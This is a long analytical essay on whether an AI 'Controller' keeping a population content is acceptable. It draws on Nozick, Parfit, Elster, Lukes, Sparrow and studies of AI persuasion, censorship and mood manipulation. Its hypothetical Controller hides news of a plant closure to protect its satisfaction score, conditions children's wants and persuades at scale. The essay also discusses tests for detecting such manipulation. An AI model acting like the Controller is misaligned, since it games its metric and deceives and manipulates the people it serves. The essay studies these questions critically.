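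The future Pearce describes isn't entirely voluntary, however, because he also expects parents to select embryos with higher set-points, and an embryo can't agree to that. Pearce points out that every ordinary conception is already an unpoliced genetic experiment, which is close to Skinner's argument about unplanned shaping. A Controller could use the same argument. If Pearce's complaint is that governments would do the job badly, it wouldn't apply to a Controller that did it well. If he thinks people have a right to decide for themselves even when someone else would make them happier, he is relying on something other than hedonism.

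### Nozick's experience machine

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes an "experience machine" that could give you any experience you liked. You might feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. While inside, you wouldn't know the experience was artificial. Other people could plug in too, so you wouldn't need to stay out to look after them.

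Nozick expected most readers to refuse the machine. He thought we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, and to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank is not. The machine offers more pleasure than ordinary life, so if pleasure were all that was good for us, refusing would be a mistake.

Buscicchi separates two versions of the argument. The first is that reality must be good for us because most reasonable people value it. That doesn't follow, just as the fact that most people value wealth doesn't show that a contented monk is making a mistake. The second version is better. It holds that the best explanation for so many people turning down the extra pleasure is that contact with reality is good for them and they can tell. This version fails if something else explains the refusals better.

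### Asking people who are already inside

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, proposed another explanation, that people don't like to abandon the life they are used to, whether it is real or not. To test this, he reversed the offer by asking undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place in an experience machine, and that they could now unplug.

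According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 46% of De Brigard's participants chose to stay in the machine when the story gave no details of their real life. When it said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% stayed, and when it said they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50% did. If people cared most about contact with reality, hardly anyone should have turned down Monaco. De Brigard attributed the results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he added that risk aversion may also play a part.

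The study was small, with 24 students for each version. De Brigard didn't give Nozick's original story to the same students, so his results don't show how much the reversal changed people's answers. The philosopher Basil Smith also pointed out that someone who unplugs loses everyone they know, so the students may have been loyal to their friends and not just attached to the familiar.

De Brigard's main finding has been replicated once, according to FORRT, an open-science group. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (Cova, Strickland and colleagues, 2018) reports repeats of 40 studies, including De Brigard's, of which about 70% replicated. But the replication doesn't answer Smith's objection, because in the scenario the students still lose their friends when they unplug.

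In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Dan Weijers (2013) tried to remove the bias without pushing people towards the machine. He gave versions of the story to first-year marketing and philosophy students. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 chose reality. About a third of those 66 gave reasons that the story rules out, such as worrying that the machine might break down.

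Other students read about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither is the status quo for him. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now settle in one or the other for good. About 55% of 77 students said the machine would be best for Boris himself, as did 75 of 124 in an earlier run with slightly different wording.

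That is about 40 percentage points higher than for Nozick's original, but status quo bias doesn't account for the whole rise. Weijers also tested versions in between, and his workshop slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), break down the change. Removing irrelevant details added 16 points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and dividing the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality added another 12. Only the last change was aimed directly at status quo bias, though deciding for a stranger may also reduce it.

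The slides also bear on Smith's point about friends. Weijers offered a tidied-up version of Nozick's machine to 140 people in the United States, and 42% said they should accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own, and acceptance rose to 68%. Staying out would not have brought the second group's families back. These results come from a conference talk, but they suggest that when people say they want reality, much of what they want is the company of particular people. The soothing messages don't take Maria away from her friends, so someone who refuses Nozick's machine to stay with friends might not object to the messages.

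### What the surveys can show about value

Life in the machine is far more enjoyable for Boris, so someone might choose it for him and still think that reality is worth something, just less than the extra enjoyment. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said that he should choose the real life.

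The form had no box for "it makes no difference", which a convinced hedonist would want to tick. Rowland replies that the participants also explained their choices, and that only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Buscicchi's freebie problem is a more serious objection. In this version, Boris gives up no happiness by living in reality. Even someone who is 99% sure of hedonism should therefore choose reality, because it might be better for him and is no worse if hedonism is right. So Rowland's result suggests that few people are certain reality is worthless, but it can't show how much happiness they would give up for it.

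Together, the two Boris studies suggest that most people put some value on reality but will give it up for enough pleasure. These results count against hedonism as a description of what people believe, and also against the view that the ordinary person would choose truth no matter what they had to give up.

Citizens under managed contentment have real jobs and families, quite unlike people in a tank, and the Controller changes how they feel about their lives. Hindriks and Douven (2018) tested something closer to this, a pill that changes people's mood but leaves their perception of the world alone. They found that 53% of people favoured the pill, compared with 29% for the machine. Buscicchi regards the pill as a different thought experiment, since it is about whether feelings should fit a person's situation rather than whether the situation should be real. That question is more relevant to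 the Controller's citizens, but the comparison still isn't exact, because people decide for themselves whether to take a pill.

In a survey at a Chinese university, Kelly Inglis (2021) asked about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives constant, heroin-like pleasure and no other experience. Only 5.3% thought this a good future that we should want to achieve. Her scenario is closer to the one Muehlhauser and Helm imagined, in which people lie quietly on the ground, than to a country with weddings and concerts. The contrast with the pill suggests that people's judgment of a contented life depends heavily on what else remains in it.

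A survey of this kind can't settle what is good for people, since a majority can be wrong, but it can show whether a judgement changes with irrelevant details. If it does, the judgement is poor evidence, and Nozick's argument loses much of its support. This doesn't support hedonism, though. Weijers concludes that his fairer version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters.

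Status quo bias would also affect a population that grew up under a Controller. If De Brigard is right about his students, most of these people would refuse an offer to leave. Their refusal would be no better evidence that they were well off than our refusal to plug into an experience machine is evidence that we are.

### Creating wants in order to satisfy them

Desire-satisfaction theories seem to avoid Nozick's experience machine objection only as long as people want their friends and achievements to be real, as most do. Buscicchi notes that, on the simple version of the theory, the minority who would like to plug in would be better off inside the machine. On that version, a Controller that made most people want to plug in would also make the machine good for most people.

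Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a sharper case. Someone proposes to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have enough of the drug to satisfy it at once. The injections give you no pleasure.

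Suppose a theory adds up your satisfied desires, giving more weight to stronger ones, and subtracts the frustrated ones. It implies that the drug gives you a large gain every morning for the rest of your life, and that whoever gave it to you did you a great favour. Hardly anyone would agree. Hedonists avoid this conclusion because the drug adds no pleasure, so they can say that it does nothing for you.

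A Controller could keep people content without a drug by teaching every child to long for the sound of a bell at noon, and then ringing one. On the simple theory that contentment is what counts, this would be one of the best uses of its budget, since ringing a bell costs almost nothing.

Parfit himself suggested counting only global desires, which concern your life as a whole or some large part of it. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, even though the addicted life contains more satisfied desires, so on this theory the drug makes your life worse. The bell would too, if people on the whole preferred not to live like that. But a thorough Controller would teach children to want the whole way of life, including the bell. The warehouse worker may well have a global desire for exactly the life she has.

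Informed-desire theories count only the desires you would have, or would want yourself to have, if you knew the relevant facts. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed counting only desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to those facts. That doesn't obviously exclude the craving, since an addict can know everything about a drug and still crave it. Peter Railton, in a 1986 essay, asked what a fully informed version of you would want your actual self to want. This informed adviser would probably tell you not to start on the drug. But if the Controller had shaped your deepest values, your adviser would start from those values, and its advice might serve the Controller's aims.

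A third repair, which the German philosopher Christoph Fehige defended in 1998, is to treat frustrated desires as bad but satisfied ones as no better than having no desire at all. On this view, creating a desire and satisfying it achieves nothing. But removing a desire is then as good as satisfying it. A Controller following this principle would have no reason to teach children to love the bell, but it would have a reason to stop them wanting to travel.

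### What each side has to answer

Anyone who defends managed contentment on hedonist grounds must accept that a person can be wrong about everything they hold dear and be no worse off for it. Shelly Kagan gives the example of a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loved him and his colleagues respected him, when they were all deceiving him for their own gain. Hedonists must say that his life went exactly as well for him as it would have if the love had been real. They can argue that our disapproval of the family is affecting how we judge the man's life. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer make a similar reply about lives in the experience machine. They think we are responding to the fact that a real life does more for other people.

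If people would feel even better lying on the ground with their brains rebuilt to enjoy it, and the pleasure would last, a defender of hedonism must also prefer that to the pleasant country with clinics and concerts. Someone who welcomes the soothing messages but not the rebuilt brains must think that something besides pleasure matters, and then has to ask whether the messages damage it too.

An opponent of this view has to explain what the citizens lose, given that they will never miss it. Yudkowsky answers that people value many things besides happiness, such as truth and real discovery, but that doesn't settle how much unhappiness each of them is worth. Most of us would let a dying man believe that his son was on the way, and few people object to antidepressants on the ground that a patient's circumstances haven't improved. If those are acceptable and the Controller's messages aren't,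 the difference may lie in consent, scale, or who benefits, none of which depends only on whether the contentment has a real cause.

The opponent also still has to answer Skinner. Some philosophers would discount adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have shrunk or changed to fit limited options, but unplanned poverty produces those as readily as a Controller does. To object to the warehouse school in particular, an opponent has to explain which ways of shaping a child's wants are acceptable, given that every child's wants are shaped by something.

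## The view that the wrong lies in how people's wants were shaped

Ana and Ruth work in the same warehouse, and both love the routine. Ana hated it when she started, but she needed the job, so she set out to enjoy it by trying to beat her own times and making friends on the night shift. Ruth went to the Controller's school, which taught her from the age of five to love routine and find travel unpleasant. They are now equally content and would give the same answers on any satisfaction survey.

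Some philosophers think the Controller wronged Ruth because of how she came to want her life, even if it is as pleasant as Ana's. They can answer Skinner that although something shapes every child's wants, some ways of shaping them are worse than others. But they then have to explain which ways are worse, which is hard.

### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster started from the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster asked why a society should judge its arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants if people limit their wants to what they can get. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the fox away from grapes he thinks are sour, even though the fox thinks so only because he is sure he can't have them. In an earlier essay on the same theme, Elster wrote that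 every variety of utilitarianism faces this problem.

The fox's new distaste is an adaptive preference. Ana, by contrast, knows that her options are limited and deliberately works on her own tastes. Elster called this character planning and thought it compatible with autonomy. But Ana and the fox both changed what they wanted because of what they could get, so he needed a way to distinguish the two cases. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three attempts to do this in Elster's book and thinks that none of them works as it stands.

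Elster writes that the fox's change is purely causal, whereas a planner changes her own wants deliberately. But Ana's efforts have causes too. Elster adds that the fox's change happens behind his back. Colburn replies that most changes in what people want happen that way, and that nobody loses autonomy by getting hungry without deciding to.

Elster's remaining suggestion is that drives shape the fox's preferences, while meta-preferences shape the planner's. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, such as Ana's wish to like her job. Colburn answers with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes. She also wants to be rid of such disobedient wants, so she suppresses this one. Her meta-preference has shaped her preferences, yet her reluctance seems more her own than her wish to obey. A Controller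 could also teach children meta-preferences.

Colburn proposes that adaptive preferences come from covert influence, which explains what a person wants only as long as she doesn't know about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting some. If the manager then tells them about the frames, some will find their own reasons for wanting ice cream and others will reject the craving, but either way the frames no longer fully explain what they want. The fox couldn't go on calling the grapes sour if he knew that he did so only because they were out of reach. Ana's liking for her job doesn't come from covert influence, because she knows exactly why she likes it.

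The app that praises Maria on the morning of the survey fails this test if she would discount the praise once she knew its purpose. Huxley's hatchery doesn't clearly fail it. Mr Foster, who works there, explains the heat tunnels to students, and the future steelworkers would dread the cold even if they had heard him. Ruth, too, might still love routine after learning how the school formed her. Colburn claims only that people must be free of covert influence to decide for themselves what is valuable, and he leaves open whether they need anything more. So a Controller that published its curriculum might satisfy his condition and still raise a generation to want whatever suited the Controller.

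Luc Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, looked instead at the result, arguing that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences while sour grapes doesn't. The fox might despise the bunch it can't reach while still preferring ripe grapes to any other food. But Ruth's preferences could be coherent, because the school had years to arrange them.

### People who don't complain

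Poverty can have the same effect as the fox's self-deception. The economist Amartya Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) describes a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, that asked widows and widowers about their health. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Sen thought the widows were no healthier, but had learned to expect so little that they didn't see their condition as something to complain about.

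The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but they didn't think anything was wrong until they learned about their situation from a government programme. She and Sen both hold that governments should look at what people are able to do and be, such as staying healthy or learning to read, not just how satisfied they are.

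Nobody designed the widows' low expectations. But an AI that maximised people's ratings of their own health would treat the widowers and leave the widows alone, since the widows' ratings could hardly go higher. It could also try to raise the widowers' ratings by lowering their expectations to match the widows'.

It doesn't follow that every adaptive preference is suspect. Most people prefer the food they grew up with, and many come to love a career they chose because a better one was closed to them. If limited options were enough to make a want suspect, most wants would be suspect. A defender of adaptive preferences can judge a want by whether the person stands by it when she thinks about it. Someone who gives up a hopeless ambition and is glad she did has made no mistake. This test is sensible for Ana, but Ruth may pass it, because she also stands by her love of routine.

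Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes about disability, raises a different problem in *The Minority Body* (2016). Many disabled people say they are satisfied with their lives, but others often dismiss this as mere adaptation. Barnes argues that the dismissal is circular, because people would call the satisfaction a distortion only if they already thought disability made life worse. A hostile majority could use the same reasoning to discount what gay people say about their lives.

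If Barnes is right, calling a preference "adaptive" can't show that anyone is badly off. For the malnourished women, a doctor could collect separate evidence without asking how they felt. A critic of the Controller needs comparable evidence for Ruth, who is well fed and healthy. Her history may be a reason to look at her life more closely, but it doesn't show what she lacks.

Overruling what people say about their own lives also invites paternalism. The philosopher Uma Narayan (2002) wrote about women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who wear the veil. They disliked some things about it and valued others, and they made a reasoned bargain with their community. An outsider who saw only brainwashing would have missed this. Nussbaum answers that governments should give people options without requiring anyone to use them, since a person with plenty of food can still choose to fast. Ruth's government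 could follow this advice by offering her honest news and cheap train tickets, which she could ignore. But these options might also make her less satisfied, so a Controller aiming for a high score would have a reason not to offer them.

### Preventing the grievance

When poverty lowers people's expectations, there may be nobody to blame, but the political theorist Steven Lukes was interested in cases where someone powerful benefits. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he described three dimensions of power. A landlord can defeat his tenants in a council vote on rents, keep rents off the council's agenda, or influence what the tenants believe and want so that high rents seem natural. Lukes thought the third dimension was the most insidious because it prevents the grievance from forming. The Controller's news service uses this kind of power when it reports only on cities where rents have doubled.

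Tenants who don't complain may be satisfied, so Lukes argued that one has to find out what they would want if they were free of the landlord's influence. One way is to compare similar places. He used Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, where East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949 and Gary didn't until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to the dominance of a single company, U.S. Steel, in Gary. Such comparisons are never perfect, because towns also differ in other ways. If one Controller ran the whole world, there would be no independent town to compare.

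In the book's 2005 second edition, Lukes accepted that he had defined power too narrowly, because people can also use power over others to benefit them, as teachers do. So a critic who shows that the Controller influenced what people want still has to explain what was wrong with the way it did so.

### What makes influence manipulative

One answer is that the Controller manipulated them. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites a review by the philosopher Robert Noggle that found three common descriptions of it: bypassing someone's reason, trickery and pressure. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a narrower definition, in which a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes them.

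Carroll and colleagues wanted to describe manipulation by an AI whose designers never intended it, so they proposed four things to examine:

- **Incentive:** whether influencing people would increase the AI's reward during training.
- **Intent:** whether it makes sense to understand the AI as planning how its behaviour will affect its objective. This doesn't require the AI to have a mind like ours.
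- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of the way the AI is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** whether the person is worse off than if the AI had not acted.

Suppose the Controller learns that the car plant in Maria's town will close in three years, and that nothing can save it. An announcement would make the town miserable, so the Controller keeps the closure out of the news. Maria buys a house near the plant. Her neighbour Tom, who is 91, dies a year later without having to worry about the closure.

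Under Susser et al.'s definition, this may not be manipulation. The Controller acted deliberately and in secret, but it was trying to protect people's moods, not influence their decisions. Maria's purchase was a side effect. It is also unclear whether she had a weakness the Controller could exploit, since everyone relies on other people for news. If the Controller had hidden the closure to stop workers from moving away, the definition would fit much better.

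The four tests cover incentive, intent, secrecy and harm. The Controller has an incentive to hide bad news, because bad news lowers its score. To test for intent, an investigator could stop bad news from affecting the survey. If the Controller then began publishing it, that would suggest it had been hiding the news to protect its score. The Controller is clearly keeping the news secret. Whether this causes harm depends on the person. Maria will lose money on her house, but Tom may have been better off not knowing.

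Carroll and colleagues don't combine the tests into a single verdict. They think manipulation probably has to be covert but doesn't necessarily have to be harmful, because some apparent manipulation may benefit people. One example is a form that makes people organ donors unless they object. Their approach suits managed contentment better than the narrower definition does, because it also covers influence on moods. But the harm test depends on the old dispute about what well-being is. A hedonist would say the Controller benefited Tom, while someone who values knowledge would say Tom also lost something.

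The Controller could also ask permission by telling everyone that it holds back upsetting news they can do nothing about, and exempting anyone who objects. Carroll and colleagues would call this persuasion if people knew about the influence and meaningfully agreed to it, and coercion if they knew but didn't agree. Some patients make a similar agreement with their doctors. But Ruth's school could have taught her to agree, so her permission would mean less than that of a patient meeting a doctor for the first time.

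### Telling education from conditioning

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call for a new field of research that would separate permissible preference change from manipulation. They think it should consider two kinds of meta-preference, which are preferences about what to want and about how one's wants may change. A man might want to enjoy exercise and be happy for a friend to encourage him, but refuse to be hypnotised into it.

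This helps explain why Diana's personal trainer seemed acceptable and Bob's conspiracy feed didn't, even though the two cases used the same numbers. When Diana has energy, she wants to be nudged later on, but nothing suggests that Bob ever wanted to be changed.

But meta-preferences can't settle every case. Franklin and colleagues point out that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. They also reject asking what a person would want after calm, informed reflection, because some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional. Deciding which state of mind should count requires already knowing the person's meta-preferences. They leave it to future research to determine when changing someone's preferences is permissible.

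Therapy is a fairly easy case, because a man who asks a therapist to treat his fear of spiders knows how the treatment works and can stop at any time. Education is harder, because a five-year-old can't agree to a curriculum. Carroll and colleagues mention AI systems that choose the order of maths exercises. Such a system is supposed to change what its pupils believe, so a rule against all deliberate influence would make it useless. Asking former pupils whether they approve doesn't help much, since Ruth approves of her schooling.

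The philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea of a child's "right to an open future" (1980) is more useful here. Parents and schools can't avoid shaping a child, but they should leave her able to choose among different lives when she grows up. A good maths teacher gives pupils more options and leaves them free to give up maths, whereas Ruth's school took options away by teaching her to find travel unpleasant. This is probably the best answer to Skinner, although openness is a matter of degree. A child who spends ten years training as a violinist also loses other futures, but few people think her parents have wronged her.

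In a 2023 series of essays on AI and value change, Nora Ammann also judges a change by whether the person can still direct it. She adds that an AI can do wrong by preventing legitimate changes as well as by causing illegitimate ones. A Controller might make life so comfortable that nobody outgrew the tastes they had at twenty, even if it never altered anyone's wants.

None of these tests determines what to do about Ruth once she is forty. If a new government retrained her to love travel without asking, it would repeat the school's mistake. It could tell her the truth and make travel cheap, but if she still preferred the warehouse, it would have to leave her there.

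### A kind master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has an objection that applies however people's wants were formed. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) begins with Minsky's 1970 remark that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Sparrow thinks that making sure a superintelligence stays friendly, as many people who worry about it want to do, would not address the problem, because we would still be pets even if our owner were kind.

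He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to take account of the interests and opinions of the people it affects. A dog with the run of the house is dominated in this sense, because it has that freedom only for as long as its owner allows it.

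Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for our own good would still leave us unfree, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator unless people can effectively resist him. The same would be true of an AI that merely carried out our decisions, since writers on superintelligence generally assume that we couldn't stop it if it did something else. Sparrow admits that imagining an AI guaranteed never to want to harm us pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits, but he thinks we would still be unfree if it *could* harm us if it wanted to. In his view, only an AI that was unable to act against us would leave us free. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and warns that fixed motives would be dangerous if they were slightly wrong.

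The best reply comes from an older debate about Pettit's theory. In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), the philosopher Matthew Kramer imagined a gentle giant who could easily rule his neighbours but has no wish to, and lives alone in the hills. Kramer argued that the giant's ability to interfere doesn't by itself make them unfree, since what matters is how likely he is to do it. If Kramer is right, a reliably friendly AI might take away very little freedom. The reply works less well for a Controller, which, unlike the giant, interferes every day by running the schools and choosing the news.

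Sparrow's argument applies equally to a Controller that builds clinics and tells the truth, because he objects to having a Controller at all. Managed contentment mainly makes the problem harder to see. Pettit suggests that free people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference, but Sparrow notes that this test works only if people tend to judge their relationships accurately. Soothed citizens might feel at ease with a master they could never remove. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should accept life as an AI's pets, so even he doesn't think freedom outweighs everything else.

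### Losing options one nudge at a time

People could also lose control gradually to an AI that never set out to rule them. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, consider AI systems that do what people intend or would approve of. They define agency roughly as having valuable goals to choose from in future and the means to achieve them. In symbols, a person's agency at time t is

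F(t) = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₖ),

where each g is a goal open to the person at that time, and f rates how much it would contribute to their well-being and how achievable it is.

Mitelut and colleagues argue that an AI that seeks approval will tend to simplify people's goals, because simple goals are easier to satisfy. People might not notice, because they can feel in control without being in control. They cite research suggesting that people favour actions they have more control over, even when other actions would be better.

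They illustrate the argument with a small simulation. A simulated person chooses 10,000 times among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. Random events keep changing how much the person values each action, but without an AI the person goes on choosing all four about equally often. The researchers then add an AI that recommends whichever action it estimates the person values most. Each recommendation makes the person value that action slightly more, by 1/200 the size of the random changes. Because these small increases add up while the random changes tend to cancel out, the person ends up choosing almost nothing but one action. An AI that has information only about the person's original values has a weaker effect, but the person still stops choosing some of the actions.

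The person's total reward was higher with the AI than without it. By that measure alone the experiment was a success, but Mitelut and colleagues call this type of result catastrophic for humanity's future. They assumed that recommending an action makes people value it more, so the simulation shows only what could happen if advice works that way. Real people may not respond like this, since some react against advice or get bored.

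Mitelut and colleagues also consider whether losing agency matters, since people already give up some freedoms to live together, such as the freedom to shout "fire" in a crowded theatre. In reply, they ask who would have the right to make such a bargain for everyone, and whether handing nearly all control to AI could ever be safe. They want developers to protect agency as a separate goal, so that an AI couldn't trade it away for more approval.

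A reader of the online summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* doubted that AI needs a separate goal of preserving agency. The reader argued that people value having several good options, so an AI that properly learned human values would learn to preserve them. The reply was that human values are flexible, and that an AI that balances agency against other values may gradually reduce it. The paper's simulation can't settle this disagreement, because the simulated person cares only about the four actions and not about keeping more than one of them available.

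## Whether a population could be kept content

Mitelut and colleagues had to assume how people respond to an AI's advice, but other researchers have run experiments on real people. Their results give a rough idea of how far a Controller could change what people believe, feel and want. Beliefs, feelings and wants don't always change together. A man may believe every cheerful report about the economy and still be miserable, and a woman may want to talk to a chatbot more each week while enjoying it less. So an AI that can change people's minds about rent control may not be able to make them content.

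### Changing beliefs through conversation

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults and had language models argue with them about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. One version of GPT-4o moved their ratings by almost 12 points compared with a control group. In an earlier experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

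The persuasion came mostly from facts. A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the particular person added less than half a point on average. That small gain is evidence against the idea that a Controller could find exactly the right words for each citizen, at least in politics.

The most persuasive settings also produced less accurate claims. When the same version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a different model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the false claims may just be a by-product of making so many claims.

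*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 skilled debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its advantage seems to come from how much it can say in 15 minutes rather than from a deeper understanding of the other person.

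The AI also changed what people did. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of this wore off. In September 2026 the researchers questioned the participants again. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. (The researchers hadn't registered their plans for this follow-up in advance, as they had for the main experiments.)

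A Controller could therefore probably shift opinion on a policy quickly, but it would have to keep persuading people for the shift to last. Neither study measured how satisfied people were with their lives, and persuading a tenant that rent control is a bad idea doesn't necessarily make her feel better about her rent.

### Changing beliefs by leaving things out

A Controller that runs the news doesn't have to win arguments. In *Spin Dictators* (2022), Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue that many modern autocrats stay in power mainly by convincing people that they govern well, and use much less open violence than Stalin or Mao did. In Peru in the 1990s, for example, Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence service, bribed judges, politicians and television channel owners, and kept records. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido studied those records in 2004 and found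 that he paid a typical channel owner about a hundred times as much as a typical politician.

He hadn't bought a small cable channel called Canal N. In September 2000 it broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman, and by the end of November Fujimori was out of office. Guriev and Treisman also point out that people judge a ruler partly by their own standard of living, so good news on television is less convincing in a recession.

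The best experiment on selective information took place in Beijing between 2015 and 2017. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students 18 months of free access to a tool that bypasses China's internet censorship. Only 55% of the students given only this access activated it. Among those who used it actively, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news. By comparison, 86% of the students who were offered a free subscription to a video service activated it within a week.

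Another group got the tool along with four months of encouragement. Newsletters about foreign media came first and had little effect. Then came quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer. The answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students started reading the site and kept reading it after the payments stopped. At the end, about 23% of them paid to keep the tool.

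Reading the foreign news changed the students' opinions considerably. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the government's performance on the economy and on politics about 1.3 points lower than students who hadn't seen it. They also trusted the central government about a fifth less. The final survey came 13 months after the encouragement ended, so the effects long outlasted the experiment's small rewards. A check at the start suggested that students weren't hiding their real views from the researchers, since letting some of them express distrust anonymously produced almost the same figure as asking directly.

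This is some of the strongest evidence that controlling information can keep people satisfied, but the students rated their government, not their lives. People can dislike their government and still be happy with their lives. The students also came from two universities, one of them among the best in the country, and had better prospects than most people.

Chen and Yang's results also suggest how a Controller might lose control. When one student read about a censored event, her roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. In their simulation, censorship survived when many more students received free access, because few of them would use it to read the news. If every student had also received the encouragement, the news would have reached the whole student population. So censorship depends on people not realising what they are missing, and a fairly cheap campaign could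 change that, though a Controller would presumably prevent it.

The newly informed students were no more likely to protest than the other students, but more of them planned to attend graduate school abroad. The share with such plans was 21% among the other students and 13.5 percentage points higher among the newly informed. Emigration might remove people who don't fit in, as exile to the islands does in Huxley's *Brave New World*, without forcing anyone to leave.

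### People who are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks we exaggerate how easily large numbers of people can be fooled. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people evolved to check what others tell them against what they already believe, and to consider whether the speaker knows the subject and means well. On this view, propaganda mostly fails, and where it seems to succeed, it usually matches what people were already inclined to think.

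There is good evidence that mass persuasion has limits. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) found that anti-Semitic broadcasts on Nazi radio worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and backfired where there was little. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American political campaigns. Their best estimate was that leaflets, calls, visits and advertisements had no effect, on average, on which candidates people voted for in general elections.

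The experiments with AI fit part of Mercier's account, because people changed their minds when they heard many apparent reasons. But people were bad at telling which reasons were true. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). The AI also persuaded people who weren't already inclined to agree, since 48% of those who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI.

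Mercier could reply that these people were in a paid study and few had much to lose by being wrong about UK policy. People usually check claims more carefully when a mistake would hurt them. If so, the Controller could mislead Maria more easily about rents in the next country than about her own rent, and it couldn't convince her that her toothache didn't hurt.

His argument is less reassuring about selective information, because people can only check messages that reach them. More than 99% of the students in Chen and Yang's study knew that China censors the internet, but they underestimated how much they would learn from the censored information.

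Mercier also argued in 2023, with Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown, partly because anyone who wants false stories can already find more than enough. That is a sensible point about a country with a free press, but under a Controller, people looking for true stories would have trouble finding them.

### Changing moods

In January 2012, Facebook tried to change people's moods in a one-week experiment on 689,003 users, described in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). Facebook hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group of users and some of the negative posts from another. Users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly fewer positive words, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly fewer negative words.

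Hiding positive posts reduced people's use of positive words by only about one word in every thousand they wrote. The experiment measured words, not feelings, so it can't show whether anyone felt worse. Someone might just hold back a joke when friends seem gloomy. But hiding some posts for a week is a very mild intervention, and a Controller that chose everything a person read might have a larger effect.

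Two studies of television in divided Germany come closer to measuring contentment. In the late 1980s, people in a few parts of West Germany could receive commercial channels through an ordinary aerial. In *Television, Health, and Happiness*, Chadi and Hoffmann (2023) found that where viewing went up, life satisfaction rose and health got no worse.

In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) used formerly secret surveys to study how West German television affected East Germans. Most East Germans could watch it, but people around Dresden lived too far from the transmitters. Watching it made viewers more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of the regime, even though it showed them a richer West every evening, apparently because they used it mainly for entertainment.

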